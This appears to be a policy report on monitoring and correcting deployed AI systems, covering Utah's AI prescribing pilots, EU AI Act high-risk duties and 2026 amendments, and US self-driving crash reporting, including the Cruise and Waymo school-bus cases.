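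A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) puts the end of that stage at the 500th patient, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as roughly the next 500 patients. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

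Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. At that rate, the doctor would disagree with up to four of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. Some of these disagreements may only reflect preference, since doctors also disagree with each other, so somebody has to decide which ones count as errors.

Doctronic's equivalent figure, a match of more than 99%, probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations described in its proposal to the state. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of the consultations, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Those patients weren't asking for renewals, so the figure is less relevant than it looks.

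### What a clean record can show

Suppose that doctors review $n$ cases and find no harmful error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that the clean run leaves plausible:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Cases without a harmful error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% |
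|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 37% |
| 250 (Doctronic, each drug group) | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages by Bruce's count) | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages as first agreed) | 0.24% | under 0.01% |

A system that harms one patient in 100 would therefore pass Nolla's first stage more than a third of the time. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because most of the likely harm is irritation that ends when the patient stops the treatment. It would be a poor standard for blood thinners, where one mistake can be fatal. Because drugs differ in risk, Doctronic's switch to counting by drug group was an improvement. Under the old count, a rarely requested drug could have reached the second stage after a handful of checks. It still could if other drugs in its group make up most of the 250.

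The bounds also assume that the reviewing doctor catches every error. If the doctor catches only half, the true error rate after 500 clean cases could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, twice the figure in the table. Doctors who see the AI's answer first may well miss some errors, as the mammography experiment mentioned earlier suggests. Later patients may also differ from the first volunteers. A type of patient who makes up 1% of users has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 100.

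### Who decides when to loosen or tighten

Doctronic's written agreement based its stages mainly on counts. It names things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office has since clarified that moving from the first stage to the second needs its approval. It also says that a company must usually reach a numeric agreement rate, and writes in its FAQ that failing to do so "stops the advance." For Nolla, press reports give only patient numbers. Acne creams usually take weeks to work, so if 100 people sign up quickly, the first stage could fill before any of them know whether the treatment works. The office would then be judging the AI by whether a doctor agreed with it.

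Returning to a stricter stage of supervision is harder than moving to a looser one. The Doctronic agreement has no automatic return to full review if results worsen or if the company updates its AI, although the proposal describes regular updates. Evidence from the first 250 patients may therefore be a poor guide to how a later version performs. The director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can change Doctronic's protocol in writing. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires every party to sign an amendment, so the company could refuse one. The office could then cancel the pilot, and the threat of cancellation would probably be enough to get the company to sign, whereas the medical board can only advise.

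This still corrects a system faster than a new FDA application would, provided someone notices the fault. A weekly sample is good at catching sudden failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a doctor reviews 20 of them. If 1% are harmful, each week's sample has about an 18% chance of including at least one. On average, the doctor would find the first after five or six weeks, by which time about 11 patients would have received one. If a bad update pushed the rate to 10%, the first week's sample would have an 88% chance of catching an example. But detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 790 reviewed cases by the sample-size formula above, or 40 weeks of a one-year pilot.

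Nolla also asks patients each week how they are doing and refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. This should catch irritation sooner than a random sample would, as long as patients keep answering. The doctor could add the cases the software rates as most concerning to the weekly sample, but would have to count them separately, because they would make the overall error rate look too high.

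### Federal law, licences and lawsuits

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device, whether it needed FDA's permission, and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe. The office responds to such concerns by saying that its agreements don't interfere with FDA's powers. That is true, but it leaves companies unsure whether they are breaking federal law.

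Looser supervision may even make the federal problem worse. From Nolla's second stage on, no doctor sees the AI's advice before the patient gets the prescription, so the company would find it harder to claim FDA's exemption for software whose advice doctors can check. FDA could then act against the product even if its results satisfy Utah.

Each prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence so that a responsible person stands behind it, but a named physician who has seen nothing of the case and faces no discipline adds little supervision. In the Doctronic agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if that physician had no direct contact with the patient. The office maintains that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with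 that promise.

Patients can still sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance or cover the risk themselves. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office found these clauses in its May review and proposed removing the disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. Nolla's agreement bans such disclaimers and requires the company to submit its terms before launch.

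The office also now meets regularly with an AI working group from the medical board. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects similar tension between agencies in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also run sandboxes.

### From a pilot to a permanent rule

These lessons reached the next contract within months. Permanently revising a rule takes longer because only the legislature, or the licensing agency through its own rulemaking, can change it for everyone. The office must report its findings and any laws it recommends to the legislature by 30 November each year. Nolla's pilot ends on 5 October 2027, so its full results could go into that year's report and the legislature could act on them in early 2028. Without an extension, Nolla would have to stop prescribing this way months before a new law could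 replace its agreement.

The office has supported new laws before, including a 2025 act that restricts what mental-health chatbots may do with users' information. It had signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It is unclear whether ElizaChat's results influenced the act.

A permanent rule would also need better evidence than the stages provide. The stages test whether a doctor agrees with the AI, but the argument for changing the law is that patients will be healthier if they don't have to wait for a doctor. The office admits it doesn't know how people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients, and the agreement includes no comparison group. The state could use pharmacy records to create one. It could then check whether Doctronic's patients go without their drugs less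 often than similar patients who renew through a clinic, and whether more of them are hospitalized.

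## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

While Utah supervises one company's product at a time, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes monitoring and correction a legal duty for whole categories of AI system. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. These are either medical devices and other products that already need an outside safety check, or systems used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. Most duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

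*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the Act's terms, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

### Before the hiring tool goes on sale

Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks for as long as the tool exists. The vendor identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are (including under foreseeable misuse), and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Once people use the tool, the vendor must add any risks found in the monitoring data and repeat the process.

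A hiring tool's main risk is discrimination, for instance ranking applicants from an ethnic minority below equally able competitors. The vendor must test for such risks against measures and thresholds it has set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

The next step is the conformity assessment, the EU procedure for establishing that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. The vendor of a hiring tool carries out this assessment alone, checking its own quality system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools if self-assessment proves inadequate.

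A vendor can also argue that its tool is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The vendor must document that reasoning, and an authority that disagrees can order it to comply with the high-risk requirements.

### Monitoring by the retailer and the vendor

Under Article 26, the retailer must put competent people in charge of the tool, monitor it according to the vendor's instructions and pass on relevant findings. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authority, even if no one has confirmed the fault. But because the instructions define what the retailer monitors, a vendor that writes vague instructions will get little useful information back.

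Article 72 requires providers to plan and carry out post-market monitoring. A provider must actively collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This is broader than the American duty to report individual device failures because it includes gradual decline. However, Article 72 doesn't set how often the provider must measure performance, and the provider doesn't have to send the results to an authority unless the authority asks.

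Ground truth is especially hard to get in hiring. The retailer learns how well the people it hired do their jobs, but never how well the rejected applicants would have done. The performance of new staff may look fine even if the tool rejects good candidates. The retailer can compare how often the tool shortlists different groups, but a gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in experience.

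The vendor and the retailer may also delete records too soon. Each must keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. A retailer that appraises new staff after a year would need to keep the logs longer to compare the appraisals with the original scores.

### Reporting and correcting a fault

A serious incident is the Act's term for an event that a provider must report to an authority. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the vendor has established that the system probably caused the event, and sets these outer limits:

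| Serious incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach that harms people in several member states, so a discriminatory tool sold across the EU might fall under the two-day limit. But the two days start only when the vendor or the retailer becomes aware of the incident. Unlike a death, which is usually obvious, discrimination may go unnoticed until someone compares hundreds of applications.

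Under Article 20, a vendor with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. After a serious incident, the vendor must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule is sensible because repairs may remove evidence of what went wrong, and the vendor doesn't have to wait for permission to make them.

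Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce product rules. They can examine the vendor's documentation and the tool's training and test data, and can demand the source code if those aren't enough. An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. If it then finds a breach, it can order a correction, to be made within 15 working days at most.

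A vendor that fails to comply can lose access to a member state's market. The Commission and the other member states then have three months to object to the restriction. If nobody objects, it stands and the authorities in the other member states must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. A dangerous tool could therefore stay on sale in one country for months after another has banned it.

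The authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This power would suit a case like that of Mia, the mammography program whose recall rate jumped after an upgrade to the X-ray machines. If the fault lies in a technical standard that the vendor followed, the Commission must start the procedure for challenging it, so a dispute about one tool can lead to that standard being revised.

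There is no deadline for the authority's evaluation or for showing that a correction worked, so the full loop could take far longer than 15 working days.

### When an update needs a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and documented.

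This resembles the predetermined change control plan for American medical devices, with one large difference. FDA agrees to the American plan beforehand, whereas the hiring tool's vendor both writes the list of changes and assesses it. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the think tank's series support or input.)

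CERRE examines several changes to the hiring tool. It considers the first in the table likely to be a substantial modification and treats the others as uncertain. The last column gives the main factor in each case.

| Change | Who makes it | Main point to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking current staff for promotion using attendance and appraisal data, and scoring videos of candidates | Retailer | New purpose, data and functions |
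| Ranking applicants for all jobs | Retailer | The assessment covered only entry-level jobs |
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Retailer | Whether the assessment covered retraining and its effect on different groups |
| Changing the score weights and lowering the cut-off | Retailer | The vendor offers these settings but may not have tested every combination |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Whether the assessment anticipated a change this large |

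For the yearly retraining, the vendor could write "we will retrain the tool on recent applications", or it could specify the data, the tests and the largest acceptable gap between groups. The Act requires a detailed description of planned changes but doesn't define how much detail is enough. If the short version is enough, a vendor could exempt almost any update. If the plan must get every detail right, few vendors will be able to plan for problems they haven't met. The better reading is that the plan needs at least a test and a limit, because the exemption covers changes to performance that the provider has determined in advance, and the short version doesn't determine anything about performance.

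It is also unclear whether a tool "continues to learn" if staff retrain it once a year. The general definition may protect the vendor anyway, since it excludes any change that the vendor foresaw or planned. But that wording is looser, so a vendor could claim afterwards to have foreseen many changes.

It is also unclear how much a change must affect compliance to require a new assessment. CERRE recommends general criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and don't require one, like those the EU already has for medical software. It also notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests on parts of a product that a modification doesn't affect. If authorities apply this to AI, a new assessment might cost much less than the first.

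Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the retailer finds that the tool favours one group and adjusts the weights to correct this. If the adjustment counts as substantial, the retailer becomes responsible for the whole system. The original vendor must help by supplying documents and technical access and disclosing known weaknesses, but many retailers would find it safer to switch the tool off and wait. The rule may therefore discourage corrections by the company that sees the problem first.

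General-purpose assistants are even harder to fit into these rules. CERRE describes a company where all staff have an assistant and the human resources department starts using it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If this changes the assistant's purpose to recruitment, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But the assistant has no earlier conformity assessment against which to judge the change. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would let them rank applicants without any of the safeguards for high-risk systems.

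### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, so the EU can revise a rule in about eight months. The delay wasn't based on any measurement of how AI systems were performing, but another part of the regulation did respond to harm in use by banning, from 2 December 2026, systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

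The amendments also weakened the planned rules on monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the Commission must now instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is reasonable, since a hiring tool and a medical scanner need different measurements. But two vendors of hiring tools may now measure different things, which would make it hard for an authority to tell which tool is worse.

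Some systems now come under the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of the national authorities. The Office supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions including regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, a model developer that sells its own hiring tool reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while a small vendor that builds a similar tool on the same model reports them to a national authority.

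The AI Office can inspect premises, order corrections and impose fines. It must first share its preliminary findings with the company and give it access to the Office's file. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Office's decisions. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

During an investigation, a company can offer commitments. The AI Office can make these binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or its information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. This could work well for AI systems that change. For example, a vendor could promise to check its shortlisting rates every three months and suspend the tool if the gap between them passes a certain size. A later decline might count as a material change. However, the AI Office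 doesn't have to reopen a case, and without regular measurements in the commitments it may never learn that the facts have changed.

Each member state also has until 2 August 2027 to open at least one AI sandbox, and the AI Office may open one for the systems it supervises. A company in an EU sandbox develops and tests its system before release, under a plan agreed with the authority. The plan may include tests in real conditions. Utah's pilots supervise a service patients already use, whereas an EU sandbox mainly helps a company prepare for sale. The amendments also allow makers of medical devices and some other regulated products to test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox.

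### Monitoring duties that start before the classification rules

The amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties in Articles 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page in a tracker of digital laws, treats both articles as applicable since that date for AI in regulated products. These duties were originally due to start for such products in August 2027, so on this reading, a law meant to give companies more time brought them forward by a year. The Commission's original proposal supports this interpretation because it also limited the delay to those three sections.

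There are also good arguments that Articles 72 and 73 don't yet bind vendors. They apply to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems isn't yet in force. If they applied now, a vendor would have to monitor whether its tool still meets requirements that don't yet bind it, using data from a retailer that has no monitoring duty. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the classification rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Every hiring tool now on sale will be in that group if it stays on the market until then, so a literal reading would exempt its vendor from Articles 72 and 73 today.

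The guidance doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published before the amendments, gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same date. But the monitoring guidance is due three months before the hiring rules begin, which makes more sense if vendors need their plans in December 2027.

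The early start is therefore a weak basis for a fine, because a company could argue that no rule in force made its system high-risk. A cautious vendor might still start monitoring now, since it will need the data later.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111, a private company that lawfully sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model indefinitely. It doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

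The amendments also widened this exemption. When Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* appeared, the cut-off was still 2 August 2026, even though the requirements were being postponed. The final text moves the cut-off to match the new dates, so vendors of hiring tools have another 16 months to put exempt systems on the market.

Suppose a vendor discovers in 2028 that its exempt tool shortlists too few minority applicants. A thorough repair might count as a significant change, and the vendor would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. If it did nothing, the Act would impose no new duties on it. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. But an older tool has never had a conformity assessment, so the vendor has no list of planned changes to rely on.

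The exemption has a good justification, since companies sold these systems lawfully, and forcing them all to comply at once would be expensive and might remove useful products. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply. Most software vendors have to update their products to keep their customers, so few hiring tools will stay unchanged for long. The incentive to keep the exemption is more likely to affect which kind of update a vendor chooses than whether it updates at all, because small patches could preserve the exemption where a proper repair would end it. An exception for changes that only correct a measured fault would reduce this problem, but the Act has none.

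### Checking for bias without collecting too much

A retailer can't check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity. EU data-protection law treats ethnicity, health and religion as special categories of personal data and generally forbids their use. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, extends this exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The article already applies, so companies can look for bias before the high-risk requirements take effect.

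Companies may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The article allows deployers to check for bias but does not require them to.

An example shows how much data a check needs. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of majority applicants ($p_1$) and 20% of minority applicants ($p_2$), and there are $k = 9$ majority applicants for each minority applicant. The number of minority applicants needed to detect the gap is

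$$m = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)(1+1/k)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)/k + p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

where $\bar p = 0.29$ is the overall shortlisting rate. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as in the earlier loop-time example, $m$ is about 132. A retailer with 100 applicants a week, ten of them from the minority, would need 13 weeks. If only a quarter of applicants disclosed their ethnicity, it would need about a year, even assuming that those who answered were typical.

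The vendor could reach that number much faster by combining data from several retailers, but the retailers can't send the vendor their applicants' ethnicity records. They could probably send total counts instead, if nobody could identify an individual from them. The vendor could then spot a gap but would have less information for finding the cause.

The deletion rule also makes repeated monitoring difficult. The retailer needs new data on ethnicity to show that a correction has worked, and more later to check that the bias hasn't returned. The restrictions protect applicants, who could be harmed if an employer misused the data or if it leaked. A workable compromise would be to collect the data for short, regular checks and keep only the totals, but authorities might not accept regular checks under a provision meant for exceptional use.

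### Medical AI under two laws

Medical AI has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulations, but the Act avoids some duplication. A device maker goes through a single assessment under device law, which also covers the Act's requirements. The maker can add the Act's monitoring to its existing plan. Under Article 73, it reports only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because injuries and deaths are reported through the device system. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product laws already give equal or better protection.

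Changes to AI medical devices still fall under two sets of rules. An update to a mammography program may be minor under device law but a substantial modification under the AI Act, or the other way round. The maker has to classify a correction under both laws before releasing it.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of medical device law that would move these devices to the part of the Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly, so device law would have to cover AI. The 2026 amendments made this move for machinery but not for medical devices. Moving medical devices would give their makers one main set of rules and one set of officials who know the products, but the Act's requirements on bias, logs and monitoring could be lost. For machinery, the European Union guarded against this by ordering the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law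 by August 2028. A similar guarantee for medical devices would address much of this concern.

Neither law deals well with systems that depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a predeclared plan, and its estimates improve. But the second program now receives scores unlike those its own vendor tested it on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither program has necessarily had a substantial modification. Article 72 requires vendors to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but a vendor may not know which other programs a hospital has connected to its own.

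### Relying on documents from before release

Critics object that the Act depends too heavily on what companies write before a system goes on sale. The hiring tool's vendor defines the tool's purpose, chooses the tests, lists future changes and declares that the tool complies. TRENDS Research describes a checkpoint after which officials presume that a product complies, and that description fits this part of the Act well.

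Defenders of the Act can reply that the vendor must keep its documentation up to date, revise its risk assessment and collect data throughout the tool's lifetime, and that authorities can ask for the results or investigate. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act ignores what happens after release. It is less convincing about whether authorities will see the evidence, because an authority that hasn't received an incident report or a complaint may have no reason to ask for it.

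The Act requires annual reports in one case, when police forces use AI to identify people from recorded images. A similar duty to report each group's shortlisting rates from hiring tools would let authorities notice gradual changes before anyone complained. The guidance due in September 2027 could recommend such reports, but making them compulsory would require another change to the law.

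## Self-driving cars, crash reports and software recalls

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, much as the vendor of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own product. No federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives.

Afterwards, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. It can order a recall only after issuing an initial decision and hearing the maker's reply, and makers nearly always recall voluntarily before that.

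States decide who may drive on their roads, and some now require companies to get permission for self-driving cars. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a human driver and to offer them to the public. It also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Either agency can suspend the permission it gave. Texas bars its cities from regulating self-driving cars, and the state itself did not require companies to get authorisation until 2026, under a law passed in 2025.

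### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person keeps watch. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

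| Result of the crash | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an airbag deployed | Both | 5 days after the company learns of it |
| A vehicle towed away | Automated driving | 5 days after the company learns of it |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the automated car crashed alone or struck something | Automated driving | 15th of the following month |

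The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). A company that reports late or incompletely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

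The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a serious crash. The amendment also dropped tow-aways as a reason to report crashes involving Level 2 systems, introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended the requirement that several companies report the same crash. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the order kept its basic structure but that some duties became much lighter.

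NHTSA could make these changes quickly because the order rests on its power to demand information and didn't need notice and comment. The agency signed the amendment on 24 April 2025, and the changes took effect less than two months later. But the order runs for only three years. NHTSA has planned a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, which does require notice and comment.

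### Why the counts are not crash rates

The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Suppose one company reports 30 crashes and another reports 12, but the first company's cars drove 10 million miles and the second's drove 2 million. The first had 3 crashes per million miles and the second had 6, so ranking them by the published counts would wrongly put the first company's record below the second's.

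Some companies publish their mileage, but dividing crashes by miles can still mislead. A robotaxi company's sensors record even minor crashes, while the maker of a privately owned car may never hear of them. The 2025 amendment also changed which crashes companies must report, so a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect only the new thresholds. NHTSA warns on its data page that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

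Total mileage also combines miles driven on different versions of the software. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In August the company released an update that made some of them drive past stopped school buses, a problem that did not appear in the earlier miles.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

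According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They played a video of the crash, but the connection kept failing and they didn't mention the dragging. The California DMV said it had seen the footage only up to the car's first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise.

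Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. It updated the cars with safety drivers immediately and kept the driverless ones parked until they had the new software.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the Public Utilities Commission $112,500. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than the penalties, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

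Cruise could not hide the crash, but only its recordings showed everything the car did, so regulators could not judge the fault until Cruise showed them the whole video. (Incident reports for general-purpose models depend on the developer's records in the same way.) NHTSA's settlement addressed part of this problem by requiring Cruise to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. The Standing General Order does not require any company to report these regularly.

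### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Alphabet's Waymo designs its cars to stop for these buses, but also to avoid blocking them. After a software release dated 20 August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to that release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

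| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | The first case Waymo knows of; a car also drives around a bus in Atlanta as children get off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all its driverless cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
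| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency opened its investigation because of a media report on the Atlanta incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents. The Standing General Order did not help find the fault, because it defines a crash as a physical impact and these cars hit nobody.

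Most of the evidence came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. No bus driver had reported a Waymo to the school district. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's police reviewed the footage after hearing about Georgia and found violations going back to the start of the school year. The footage made violations unusually easy to verify, since it showed whether the stop arm was out, but at first nobody was looking for driverless cars.

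Austin ISD complained in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. These five violations don't prove that the updates failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing them until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

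The later violations are harder to explain away. By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Before the fix, the district had recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Allowing for holidays, there were roughly five weeks of school between the letter and mid-January, so an unchanged fleet would have produced about 7.5 more violations. The cameras recorded five. If violations occur independently, the chance of seeing five or fewer with no improvement at all is

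$$P(X \le 5) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-7.5}\,7.5^k}{k!} \approx 0.24$$

The fix may have helped, but a drop of this size would happen by luck about one time in four.

At least one of the January cases involved a different error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker said no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but fixing the car's judgement about blocking buses would not have prevented the worker's wrong answer.

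Some violations may also have happened before the August release. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those came before the release, it can't have been the only cause.

### Where the investigations stand

NHTSA closed its original investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. This shows that the behaviour continued, but not whether it became rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect further incidents. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in eight months of school afterwards (invented numbers), most would have come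 after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examined the filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. It also notes that opening a query isn't a finding that the fix failed. The query could lead to a new or wider recall.

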